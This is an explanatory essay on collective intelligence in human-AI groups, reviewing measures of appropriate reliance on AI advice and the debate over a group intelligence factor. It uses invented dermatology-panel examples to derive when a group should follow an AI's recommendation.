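# Collective intelligence as a goal for human-AI systems, and what it means for a group to rely on AI appropriately

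## Reliance by one person and decisions by a group

Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group, with or without machines in it, to solve problems and make good decisions together. Juries, committees and clinical teams now often have a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they decide, and several research programmes propose judging such human-AI systems by their collective intelligence. A separate, larger literature covers reliance, meaning what people do with AI advice. Most of its studies measure one person at a time, and it is not obvious how to apply their measures to groups.

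In a hypothetical example, three dermatologists must decide from a photograph whether a mole is a melanoma. Marta and Ivo each write down "melanoma", and Dan writes "harmless". Then an AI system classifies the mole as harmless. Marta keeps her judgement, Ivo changes his, and Dan has no reason to change his. The panel votes two to one to send the patient home, although the mole is a melanoma.

Marta relied on the AI well, since she kept her correct answer despite its wrong advice. Ivo did not, because he gave up a correct answer to follow it. Nobody can tell whether Dan did, because he had settled on "harmless" before he saw the AI's output. The panel had a correct majority before the advice and a wrong one after it, so the advice made its decision wrong, although only one of the three members did anything a researcher could count as a lapse. If Dan had also started with the correct answer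 and kept it, Ivo's lapse would have been the same but would not have harmed the patient, because the panel would have voted two to one for melanoma.

How the members use advice and how often the panel's decision matches the AI's are separate questions, and neither answer shows how good the panel's decisions are.

### Measuring one person's reliance

Appropriate reliance usually means following AI advice when it is correct and keeping one's own judgement when the advice is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Much of this vocabulary goes back to John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. For example, a client can distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it is the best available. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance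 on AI Advice*, point out that Lee and See gave misuse and disuse of automation as examples of inappropriate reliance but did not define appropriate reliance.

To fill that gap, Schemmer and colleagues borrowed a procedure from research on human advice. The person answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. When the first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) names. Switching from a wrong answer to right advice is correct AI reliance, while keeping the wrong answer is incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance. Keeping a right answer despite wrong advice is correct self-reliance, while switching to the wrong advice is over-reliance.

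Two rates summarise a run of such cases:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

Here are invented counts for Ivo over 100 moles, each either melanoma or harmless.

| Ivo's first answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
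|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Ivo's RAIR is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent, and his RSR is 7 out of 10, or 70 percent. He was right 70 times alone and 79 times with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 80 times. Researchers call it complementarity when humans and AI together beat the better of the two alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for pairs of rates that achieve complementarity, so Ivo's pair does not qualify, even though the advice improved his score.

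Measuring appropriate reliance takes two rates because an intervention can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations based on examples had a RAIR 0.3 to 32.9 percent higher than people who saw explanations based on the features of the case. Their RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 percent lower than that of people who saw no explanation. These intervals are wide, so the directions of the effects are more certain than their sizes, but a single score would have obscured the fact that there were two effects.

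Schemmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's classification raised RAIR from about 30 to 39 percent, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, while RSR barely changed (72 against 69 percent). Neither group, with or without highlighting, reached complementarity.

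### Why matching the AI is not relying on it

Ivo's final answer matched the AI's in 85 of the 100 cases: the 60 where both were right from the start, the 10 where both were wrong from the start, and the 15 where he switched. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, call this the agreement fraction. They also use a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. For Ivo that is 15 out of 30. In 70 of the 85 matching cases he had already chosen the AI's answer before seeing it, so someone who saw only the 85 percent might wrongly conclude that he accepts the AI's advice automatically.

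The same goes for errors. Without the first answers, an analyst would record that Ivo accepted 72 of 80 pieces of right advice and rejected only 7 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, and would conclude that he over-relies badly. But in 10 of the 13 cases where he accepted wrong advice, he had already made the mistake before he saw the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave all cases of initial agreement out of their rates for this reason. They also give an ethical reason, which is that a doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis because of an AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed it anyway. They also exclude the unusual case where the person and the AI both start out wrong and the person ends up right, which may be useful collaboration but is hardly reliance.

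Researchers have not settled on one definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the two rates, and ten used what the paper terms the traditional view, which considers only whether the final decision follows right advice and departs from wrong advice. The remaining two considered whether the technology's influence helps or harms. Dan, who was wrong both before and after wrong advice, counts as a case of over-reliance under the traditional view, is not counted under the two-rate view, and counts as a case of "detrimental reliance" under the third. Over-reliance figures from different experiments may therefore measure different things, so comparing them without checking the definitions can mislead.

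*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts reliance as appropriate when the final decision matches the truth. By that measure, adding written explanations to the advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), and the paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

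The first answer people are asked for may already be influenced by the AI. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people sort cases of the common cold, influenza and dengue fever with an AI tool, and noticed that repeated use of the tool could shift the answers people gave before seeing its advice. When that happens, the first answer no longer shows what the person would have thought without the AI, and the two rates leave out part of its influence.

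### Judging by the outcome or by what the person could know

All the measures so far grade reliance by its outcome. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld object to this in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under the usual definition it was right to follow the advice for the first and wrong for the second, though no lender could have told the cases apart. They prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, and not otherwise. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI 99.999 percent of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, and that choice was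 still reasonable if the AI then makes a rare error.

Outcome grading can also give full marks to decisions that differ greatly in accuracy. In another of their examples, the AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations let anyone see at once whether it is right. Avery and Blake both rely on it almost perfectly. With its help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent and Blake's from 50 to 55 percent.

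The beforehand standard has a fuller mathematical form in Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their reliance level is the probability that a person's decision *a* follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr[*a* = *y*(AI) | *y*(AI) ≠ *y*(human)]

This is Ivo's 50 percent. The appropriate level is the γ of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how often each tends to be right in cases of that kind, and always chooses the one more likely to be right. A person with a higher γ over-relies on the AI, and one with a lower γ under-relies on it.

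Suppose Ivo can see that the photograph is sharp in 20 of his 30 disagreements with the AI and blurred in the other 10. The AI is right in 18 of the sharp cases but only 2 of the blurred ones. A rational decision-maker follows the AI on the sharp photographs and Ivo's first answer on the blurred ones. The appropriate level of reliance is therefore 20 out of 30, or 67 percent, and the expected score is 86 moles out of 100 (26 of the disagreements, plus the 60 on which both were right). Ivo scored 79, seven fewer.

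Guo and colleagues answer by imagining a rational decision-maker who may follow the AI only as often as Ivo did, 15 times. Following it on 15 sharp photographs would give an expected score of 82. The four moles between 86 and 82 are what they call reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely or too often. The three between 82 and 79 are discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. (They then divide each loss by the most that combining the person and the AI could add over the better one alone, here 86 minus 80.) So Ivo *under*-relies, even though in 13 of his 21 final errors he went along with wrong advice. Guo and colleagues see the same contradiction in published experiments, where teams do worse than the AI alone, yet researchers attribute most of the loss to over-reliance.

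When Guo and colleagues reanalysed three such experiments, the split changed the diagnosis. Bansal and colleagues had given people law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations had not helped because people over-relied on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment is poorly suited to looking for complementarity. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and did better when they gave a probability than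 when they answered yes or no. Guo and colleagues estimated ideal performance from the experiments' own data, using a method that tends to overestimate it, though they report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

The standard also affects how to interpret the results of Schemmer and colleagues, who read an RAIR of 30 percent as severe under-reliance. They had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, while participants alone were right on about 55 percent. Participants who could not tell good advice from bad would therefore have done best to ignore all of it, which would have given them an RAIR of zero.

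The beforehand standard is better for judging whether a person acted sensibly, but it is harder to apply because someone has to decide what the person could have known. Fok and Weld's candidates include the AI's track record, the features of the case, the recommendation itself and any explanation that comes with it. A track record alone can never produce complementarity, because a person can use it only to decide whether to follow the AI every time or their own judgment every time. Fok and Weld hold that explanations help only as far as they let a person check the answer, while *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which also works from decision theory, argues that this is true only when an explanation directly reveals the truth. A formal account of group reliance also has to deal with the fact that what Marta could know and what Dan could know may differ, and that the panel has no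 beliefs of its own to consult.

### Three kinds of group

The three dermatologists, as described, never spoke to one another. They were a crowd in the sense that a rule, here a majority vote, combined their separate judgements. A different rule can change the group's decision even if each person relies on the AI in exactly the same way. If one vote for melanoma had been enough to order a biopsy, Marta's vote would have led to one.

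If they had discussed the case and reached one decision, they would have been a deliberating group. Marta might then have persuaded Ivo, or Dan might have cited the AI's output against her. Which is more likely depends partly on the task. Fok and Weld draw on the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's work on "demonstrability", the degree to which a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. To do this, the group needs a shared system of concepts and enough information to solve the problem. The other members must know enough to recognise a solution, and the one who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. A maths puzzle easily meets these conditions. A case like the mole in the photograph also has a right answer, but Marta cannot prove it in the discussion, so the members' confidence and the number who hold each view may influence the decision more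 than they should.

Or the three might work in different hospitals, each with their own patients, and consult the same AI system without knowing of one another. This third arrangement is a group only in a loose sense, since there is no joint decision to score. Each doctor's rates might look respectable. But if the system tends to miss one type of melanoma, all three get the same wrong advice about patients who have it, and no colleagues can outvote a doctor who follows that advice.

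## Proposals that make collective intelligence the aim

Marta, Ivo and Dan's panel misclassified a melanoma after taking advice from an AI. Whether the AI made the panel worse still depends on what people want from a panel. A hospital may care only about how many moles the panel classifies correctly, or it may also care about other things, such as how well the same doctors handle a strange rash or whether they could still do the work if the AI went offline.

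Researchers who want AI to raise collective intelligence differ in much the same way. Some want the AI to join the group as a member, and others want it to support the group's memory, attention and reasoning. Some study people and machines as one network, and others would keep the AI at the edge of a group of people who think for themselves. Most of these proposals are research programmes. The largest body of measurements they can draw on comes from groups without AI, and researchers still disagree about what those measurements mean.

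### Measuring the intelligence of a human group

Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether the same is true of groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, negotiated over limited resources, and finally played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, though the average correlation was a modest 0.28.

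They then used factor analysis to find the single score that best accounted for the differences between groups across all the tasks. This score accounted for 43 percent of the differences, and the next best for 18 percent. They called the first score *c*, by analogy with *g*, the general intelligence of individuals, which usually accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the differences between people on mental tests. In a second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the two scores accounted for 44 and 20 percent.

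The 43 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because weakly correlated tasks can produce a figure that high. With five tasks, as in the first study, the first factor would account for 20 percent of the variance even if the scores were uncorrelated. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.28, it would account for about 42 percent, since (1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5 = 0.42. A "general factor" of this size is therefore compatible with many groups brainstorming well and negotiating badly.

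Groups' *c* scores predicted results that their members' own intelligence did not. The checkers score had a correlation of 0.52 with *c* and 0.18 with the members' average intelligence, which was too weak to distinguish from chance with 40 groups. In the second study, the final task was to design a building. Intelligence predicted how well 63 people did this alone, but when groups did it, *c* was a significant predictor and the members' average intelligence was not.

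Groups also had a higher *c* when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when they shared the talking more equally. Groups with more women scored higher too, mostly because the women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

The test now runs online and samples four types of task, as Woolley describes in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, a chapter for the OECD. Groups generate ideas, choose answers (for example, in a Sudoku with more than one solution), negotiate, and coordinate on a job such as retyping a text together without overwriting one another. In one negotiation game, each member secretly picks a number, and the payoff depends on that number and on the lowest number anyone picked. Everyone does best if all choose 5, but a member who chooses 5 loses points if another member chooses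 1. In some tasks members can work separately and pool the results, while in others each person's move changes what the rest should do.

### The dispute over the general factor

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé doubts that such a factor could exist because leadership, communication and decision-making skill all affect how a team performs, and he thinks group dynamics are too complex to predict with one number.

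Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied directly in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) followed with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than the members' skills or the group's make-up did. In Woolley's account, group process was more than twice as important as individual skill.

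She also reports that whether one factor or several emerge depends partly on how researchers run the test, including whether more than one member can enter answers at once and whether the test includes all four types of task. She attributes the larger role that some studies found for individual ability to their use of too many tasks on which individual skill counts most. She may well be right, but her explanation partly supports the critics, because if the factor appears with one set of tasks and splits into several with another, *c* is partly a property of the test.

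A further problem, reported in *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), is that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce the collective intelligence factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Only seven of the 19 samples reviewed came from researchers with no tie to Woolley. Some of the failures were a matter of interpretation. Bates and Gupta, for instance, found a large first factor but attributed it to the intelligence of the individual members.

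Rowe and colleagues also pooled the studies that used *c* to predict how groups did on a later task. The average correlation was 0.26, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.40, so *c* accounted for about 7 percent of the differences in performance between groups. In the smaller set of studies that also measured members' average intelligence, the correlation between average intelligence and performance on the later task was only 0.06. That favours *c*, but in earlier meta-analyses of group performance the correlation for average intelligence was 0.28, about the same as for *c*. Around 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

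The social-skill explanation has also found little support outside the original research group. *High-performing teams* (2024) reports no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, scores on the eyes test or the share of women, but a moderate link with conscientiousness. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) points out that many people score near the top of the eyes test, so it may not distinguish well between them.

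On this evidence, groups that do well on one of these tasks probably do somewhat better on the others, partly because of how their members work together. It is much less certain that *c* is a stable trait that a hospital could measure once and rely on.

Adding an AI to the group would make the test harder to interpret. A chatbot can brainstorm, unscramble words and suggest a shopping plan by itself, so groups that used one well would improve on all these tasks. Their scores could yield a large general factor even if nobody collaborated any better. To learn whether the AI had improved the group, a researcher would also need the AI's own scores and the scores of similar groups without one.

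### The AI as a member of the group

Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, gives the most ambitious version of this idea in his book *Superminds* (2018). He defines a supermind as any group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent, such as a company, a market or a democracy. Computers can take part as tools, assistants, peers or managers. He wants researchers to ask how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before.

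That is a very high bar, since it requires at least complementarity.

Brookings' *The most important question when designing AI* (2024) sets a lower standard, which is whether AI enhances collective intelligence. The natural comparison is therefore with the same group without the AI. The article distinguishes an AI teammate, which is supposed to make the whole group more intelligent, from a co-pilot, which helps one person in it. According to the article, existing large-scale AI falls short of this standard because social media recommendation algorithms and systems that assign gig work have arguably done more to isolate and exploit people than to help them think together.

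Its evidence for something better is a simulation by Samuel Westby and Christoph Riedl. They took chat logs from teams trying to solve a mystery and built a "digital twin" of each player, a model that estimated what the player believed and what the player thought their teammates believed. Teams of twins did 11 percent better on average than the human teams they copied. Westby and Riedl also simulated prompts to the players, such as a suggestion that Player A ask Player C for evidence about the crime, and estimated that these would improve the human teams' performance by 16 percent. These results are promising for a model, but the players never saw the prompts. A real Player A might have ignored them, or Player C might have given a useless answer.

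Experiments with mixed teams of people and AI have had different results. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) cites a large body of research in which all-human teams did better than teams with autonomous agents, mainly because people shared information more efficiently with one another. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) cites work in which mixed teams scored higher and understood their situation better. Both findings can be true, since the agents and tasks differ, but together they give little reason to expect an AI to help a team just by joining it.

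The idea's implications for reliance depend on what the AI teammate does. If it gives its own diagnosis, then by Malone's standard the group should follow it whenever it is more likely to be right than the people are, even if that means following it nearly all the time. If it only suggests whom to ask, it gives no answer for the group to accept or reject, so the measures of individual reliance from the previous section do not apply. The group could follow every suggestion and still reach its own conclusion, though the suggestions would affect whose evidence it heard.

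### Support for memory, attention and reasoning

 

Gupta and colleagues propose a research agenda called COHUMAIN, short for Collective Human-Machine Intelligence. They define collective intelligence as a group's ability to solve a broad range of problems, or to keep performing as its environment changes. Their own model divides a group's thinking into three functions, each of which AI could help or harm, and they invite others to develop rival models.

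In this model, memory includes knowing who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner first described this in couples, where one partner may remember the birthdays and the other the bills, and each knows what to ask the other. AI could help by telling a new doctor which colleague has seen a rare rash before, or by matching someone who needs a skill with someone who can teach it. But it can also stop people from learning for themselves who knows what. In an experiment by Gupta and Woolley, a digital dashboard that tracked members' knowledge and specialities made teams perform worse. The teams were small enough for members to keep track without it.

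A group's attention is also limited, and its members have to know who is busy, who is free and when to work together. Groups that manage this well often work separately for a while, then respond to one another quickly in bursts. An AI could help by making each member's workload visible without overwhelming the others with detail. If it assigned all the work, however, members would have less need to pay attention to one another. Gupta and colleagues warn that this can weaken members' motivation and leave them with pieces of work that do not fit together.

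Reasoning here has a narrower meaning than usual. It is how a group decides which goals to pursue and gets its members to commit to them. An AI might notice that some members have gone quiet and prompt the group to discuss whether they still agree on the aim. The danger is that the AI also pursues its designers' aims, such as profit. If people have no clear way to influence those aims, the AI could shift the group's goals without being influenced in return.

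The three functions also affect what kind of AI the programme favours. One candidate is instance-based learning, in which an agent stores each experience as a situation, an action and its result, then estimates the value of a new action from the results it retrieves. Like people, the agent recalls recent and frequent events more readily. These models have predicted what another agent would do, even when that agent held a false belief, and an AI teammate would need to do the same with people.

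Some evidence suggests that software can improve how groups work. In experiments Woolley describes, a bot asked teams whether they had considered each member's skills before dividing up a task. The bot encouraged some useful habits, especially the use of those skills. In an experiment by Glikson and colleagues, a display of how much effort each member was making raised the group's collective intelligence, most of all in teams whose members were not very conscientious. Both tools were simpler than a modern chatbot, and neither had to solve the group's problem.

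More recently, Riedl and De Cremer (2025) argued in an editorial, *AI for collective intelligence*, that AI can strengthen all three functions. In *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence* (2025), they describe AI both as an actor that contributes to the solution and as a tool and mentor that coordinates people, so they do not treat this approach as a rival to AI membership. In a preprint, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) tested whether the three functions are separate and reported strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors. Their counts of studies, people and groups are identical to those of the 2021 analysis, so this is probably a new analysis of the same human groups. It helps describe collective intelligence in people but does not show how an AI would change it.

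Woolley proposes testing this by giving an AI to human groups and measuring how much it improves their performance across different tasks and different degrees of dependence between members. To pass, an AI would have to do more than judge moles accurately.

Under this approach, over-reliance can also mean letting a tool do the remembering or coordinating that a group's members need to practise. The dashboard in Gupta and Woolley's experiment could have done harm in this way even if it was right about everyone's expertise. A study that counts only how often people accept a tool's errors would miss this kind of over-reliance.

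### People and machines as one network

Cui and Yasseri describe a group as a network of people and AI systems linked by their relationships. The network has three layers. The physical layer contains real-world contact, the information layer contains the messages that people and machines exchange, and the cognition layer contains mental processes such as remembering and deciding, which researchers can observe only indirectly. A change in one layer can spread to the others. For example, if a hospital moved the AI's screens from the doctors' offices to the meeting room, the doctors would see its output at a different time and might form their opinions differently.

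An AI can play different roles within the same network. It may be an assistant that translates a message, a teammate that reads an X-ray with a radiologist, a coach that comments on how a team works, or a manager that allocates tasks. It may also be a robot. Each role connects it to people differently, so to judge how much a group relies on AI, we need to know who receives its output and what they pass on.

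In some of the research on human groups that Cui and Yasseri review, performance rises with the number of connections between members up to a point and then falls. They also raise a question that human groups never faced, which is how to count members when several AI agents run on the same language model. Five such agents could all make the same mistakes. They leave open the best size for a mixed group and the best ratio of people to machines.

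These proposals count a human-AI group as successful if it produces a result that its members could not have produced separately. Cui and Yasseri expect such results because people and AI have different strengths, and they list things that AI lacked in 2024, including a grasp of context and cultural meaning in language. Lists like this go out of date quickly, so the argument for combining people with AI is safer if it rests on measured differences between the errors each makes, which can persist even when the AI is better overall.

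Jason Burton and colleagues, in *How Large Language Models Can Reshape Collective Intelligence* (2024), take a similar whole-system view of language models. They expect these models to make it easier for people to collaborate online, generate ideas faster and mediate discussions. But people who get their answers from a model may stop contributing to the shared sources of knowledge that everyone, including the model's developers, depends on. The models may also give a false impression of consensus and reduce the variety of ideas. Their article is a perspective and Cui and Yasseri's is a narrative review, so both are better sources of hypotheses than of measured effects.

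Relying on AI in a way that is sensible for each person can therefore be bad for the group. One doctor may do well to consult the most accurate AI available, but if every doctor in the region consults the same one, second opinions become less useful.

### AI at the edge of a human group

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the idea of an AI teammate. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control, and that they should build powerful tools instead of imitation colleagues. For example, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture. He thinks calling a computer a teammate misleads people about what it can do and who is responsible when it fails.

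Federico Cabitza and colleagues propose a related idea for groups, an "adjunct" AI that supports people working on a problem together, and have tested it in an experiment with students. Shneiderman's argument is mainly about design and responsibility, so showing that teams with an AI member are more accurate would not by itself refute it.

Under this approach, a group succeeds when it makes good decisions that its members understand, control and can answer for. Members must also keep their skills, which can be tested by taking the AI away for a while and seeing how the group does. Members would normally form their own views before seeing the AI's output, and the group would keep an easy way to overrule the AI.

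Insisting that a group work out each answer for itself is most clearly a problem when the AI is much better than the people. The group will then reject some good advice, and if its members are doctors, patients may be harmed as a result. Gupta and colleagues also worry about tools that displace human thinking, but they are willing to let an AI coordinate the group from its centre if the members' collective abilities grow as a result.

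### One hospital panel, judged by each standard

Suppose the three dermatologists now discuss their cases at a weekly meeting. Each writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the panel makes the final decision. The doctors also diagnose rashes, for which they have no AI. A neighbouring hospital has an equally accurate panel and has started using the same system. Here are invented results from test cases with known answers.

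| Result | Before the AI | With the AI in use |
|---|---|---|
| Moles the panel classified correctly, out of 200 | 160 | 168 |
| Moles the AI alone classified correctly, out of 200 | – | 172 |
| Rashes the panel diagnosed correctly, out of 100 | 70 | 61 |
| Moles both hospitals' panels got wrong, out of 200 | 8 | 20 |
| Moles the panel classified correctly with the AI switched off, out of 200 | 160 | 160 |

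For moles, the answer to the Brookings question is favourable, because the panel gets eight more right than before. The panel falls short of Malone's standard, because the AI alone gets 172 right. He would want to know in which disagreements the doctors should have followed the AI and in which they saw something it missed.

The fall in correct rash diagnoses would trouble Gupta and colleagues. Suppose it happened because the AI gave the doctors more to discuss about each mole, so they reached the rashes late and hurried through them. All the advice they followed about the moles might have been correct. The harm would then have come from how the panel divided its attention, and discussing the rashes first might be a better remedy than following the AI less often.

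Someone studying the network would look at the neighbouring hospital. Each panel used to get 40 of the 200 moles wrong and now gets 32 wrong, but their mistakes overlap far more. If patients consulted both panels and had a biopsy whenever the two disagreed, 8 moles would have ended up with a wrong diagnosis before the AI arrived, and 20 would now. One of the hospitals might do better to buy a different system, even a slightly less accurate one, if it made different mistakes.

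Shneiderman and Cabitza would find more to like, because the doctors commit to an answer before they see the advice, make the decision, and do as well as ever when the AI is off. They would be wary of telling the panel to adopt the AI's answer every time, which is the obvious way to meet Malone's standard. That would raise the panel's score on moles from 168 to 172. But if the neighbouring hospital did the same, the two panels would make the same 28 mistakes, so a second opinion would not catch any of them.

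## What appropriate reliance by a group would require

To judge how much a group should rely on AI, we have to compare the ways it could combine its members' views with the AI's advice. The hospital panel would classify more moles correctly if it always followed the AI, but it might do better still if it counted the AI's answer as one more vote, or turned to the AI only when the doctors disagreed. So the gain from always following the AI does not by itself show that the panel relies on it too little.

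### Defining group reliance

Measures of individual reliance can't be used to make this comparison, because all three definitions that Raees and Papangelis found in use deal with one person's answers. A panel of five has five initial answers and some way of reaching a decision from them.

Call the members' judgements *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and the AI's advice *a*. The group's way of deciding is then a rule *f* that turns these into a decision *d*:

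*d* = *f*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *a*)

A majority vote that ignores the AI is one such rule, and "do whatever the AI recommends" is another. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a third, in which a person and an AI judge separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. A discussion also works like a rule, though nobody can write it down and the same opening views may lead to different decisions on different days.

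Group reliance is how far *d* depends on *a*, given the members' judgements and the rule. It is appropriate when no other feasible rule would be expected to do better, given the information and the costs. In symbols, the group should use the feasible *f* with the highest value of

E[value of the decision *f*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *a*)] − cost of using *f*

where E means the average over the cases the group can expect to face. The definition extends the one by Guo and colleagues from a single decision-maker to a rule, and a good rule likewise remains good even when it produces a wrong decision.

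A rule is feasible only if the group has everything the rule needs. If Marta notices that a photograph is blurred and tells nobody, no rule can take the blur into account. If the doctors see the AI's answer before they form a view, the panel cannot use a rule that relies on their independent first answers. The costs include the doctors' time, and the value of a decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

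### Five votes and an AI

Suppose two colleagues join Marta, Ivo and Dan. Each of the five doctors is right about 70 percent of moles, and their errors are independent, which means that once the truth is given, one doctor's error tells nothing about another's. The majority is right when at least three doctors are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
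- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five doctors are each right 70 percent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 83.7 percent of the time. Suppose they all get access to an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. A doctor working alone who can't tell its good advice from its bad would do best to copy it every time. But if all five copy it, the panel is right only when the AI is. Each doctor's accuracy rises by 10 points, while the panel's falls from 83.7 to 80 percent.

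The panel lost accuracy because it threw away what the doctors knew. To use both sources, it has to work out how many doctors' votes the AI's answer is worth. The odds that a doctor is right are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, and the odds that the AI is right are 4 to 1. If the two diagnoses, melanoma and harmless, are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from independent sources, so their logarithms add. The log-odds are 0.85 for a doctor and 1.39 for the AI, so the AI's answer is worth about 1.6 doctors' votes. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to compare an AI label on a news story with a reader's own impression.

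A vote of that weight cannot overturn four doctors who agree, because the AI and the remaining doctor have a combined weight of only 2.6. It can settle a three-to-two split, because the AI and two doctors outweigh the other three by 3.6 to 3. At least four doctors are right in 52.8 percent of cases. In another 44.1 percent, they split three to two, with the majority either right or wrong. If the AI's errors are independent of the doctors', it is right in 80 percent of those splits. The panel is then right in 0.528 + 0.8 × 0.441 = 88.1 percent of all cases.

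The five doctors who copied the AI each followed the more accurate source, as the beforehand standard for individuals recommends, but their panel did worse than it would have done without AI. Good reliance by each member is therefore not enough to make the group's reliance appropriate. It is also not necessary. In the panel that reaches 88.1 percent, every doctor could ignore the AI, and a secretary could add its vote afterwards. A researcher who tested these doctors individually would find that they never corrected a wrong answer after receiving correct advice, and would report severe under-reliance.

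Grading reliance by its outcome gives a different result. If every doctor took the AI's advice whenever it was right and resisted it whenever it was wrong, the majority would be right in 96.7 percent of cases (the AI's 80 percent, plus 83.7 percent of the other 20). But a doctor would already need to know the answer to do this, so no feasible rule achieves it. Even if doctors could rely on the AI this well, a bad voting rule could lower the group's accuracy.

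Under the best feasible rule, the panel sides with the AI in 56 percent of the cases where the AI contradicts the doctors' majority. A doctor working alone should side with the AI in 100 percent of their disagreements, and the difference is due entirely to the four colleagues.

The panel should follow the AI when the AI is more accurate than the majority it contradicts, so a more accurate AI should be able to overrule a larger majority. When the doctors split three to two, the larger side is right 70 percent of the time. When they split four to one, the four are right 92.7 percent of the time (odds of 2.33³ to 1). When all five agree, they are right 98.6 percent of the time (odds of 2.33⁵ to 1).

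| AI accuracy | Best rule for the panel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70% | Ignore the AI | With a 60% AI, the panel is right 83.7% of the time |
| 70 to 92.7% | Let the AI settle three-to-two splits | With an 80% AI, 88.1% |
| 92.7 to 98.6% | Follow the AI unless all five doctors contradict it | With a 95% AI, 95.6% |
| Above 98.6% | Always follow the AI | With a 99% AI, 99.0% |

On accuracy alone, the right policy can be full deference, in which case a panel that sometimes overrules an AI that is 99 percent accurate is under-relying on it. Whether a group should defer depends partly on its size. Nine independent doctors who all agree are right 99.95 percent of the time and should overrule the same AI.

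How far a group's reliance is from the ideal level matters less than how much the gap lowers its payoff. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoff for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to groups. If an AI is right 71 percent of the time, a panel does best by following it in every three-to-two split, but a panel that never did so would lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

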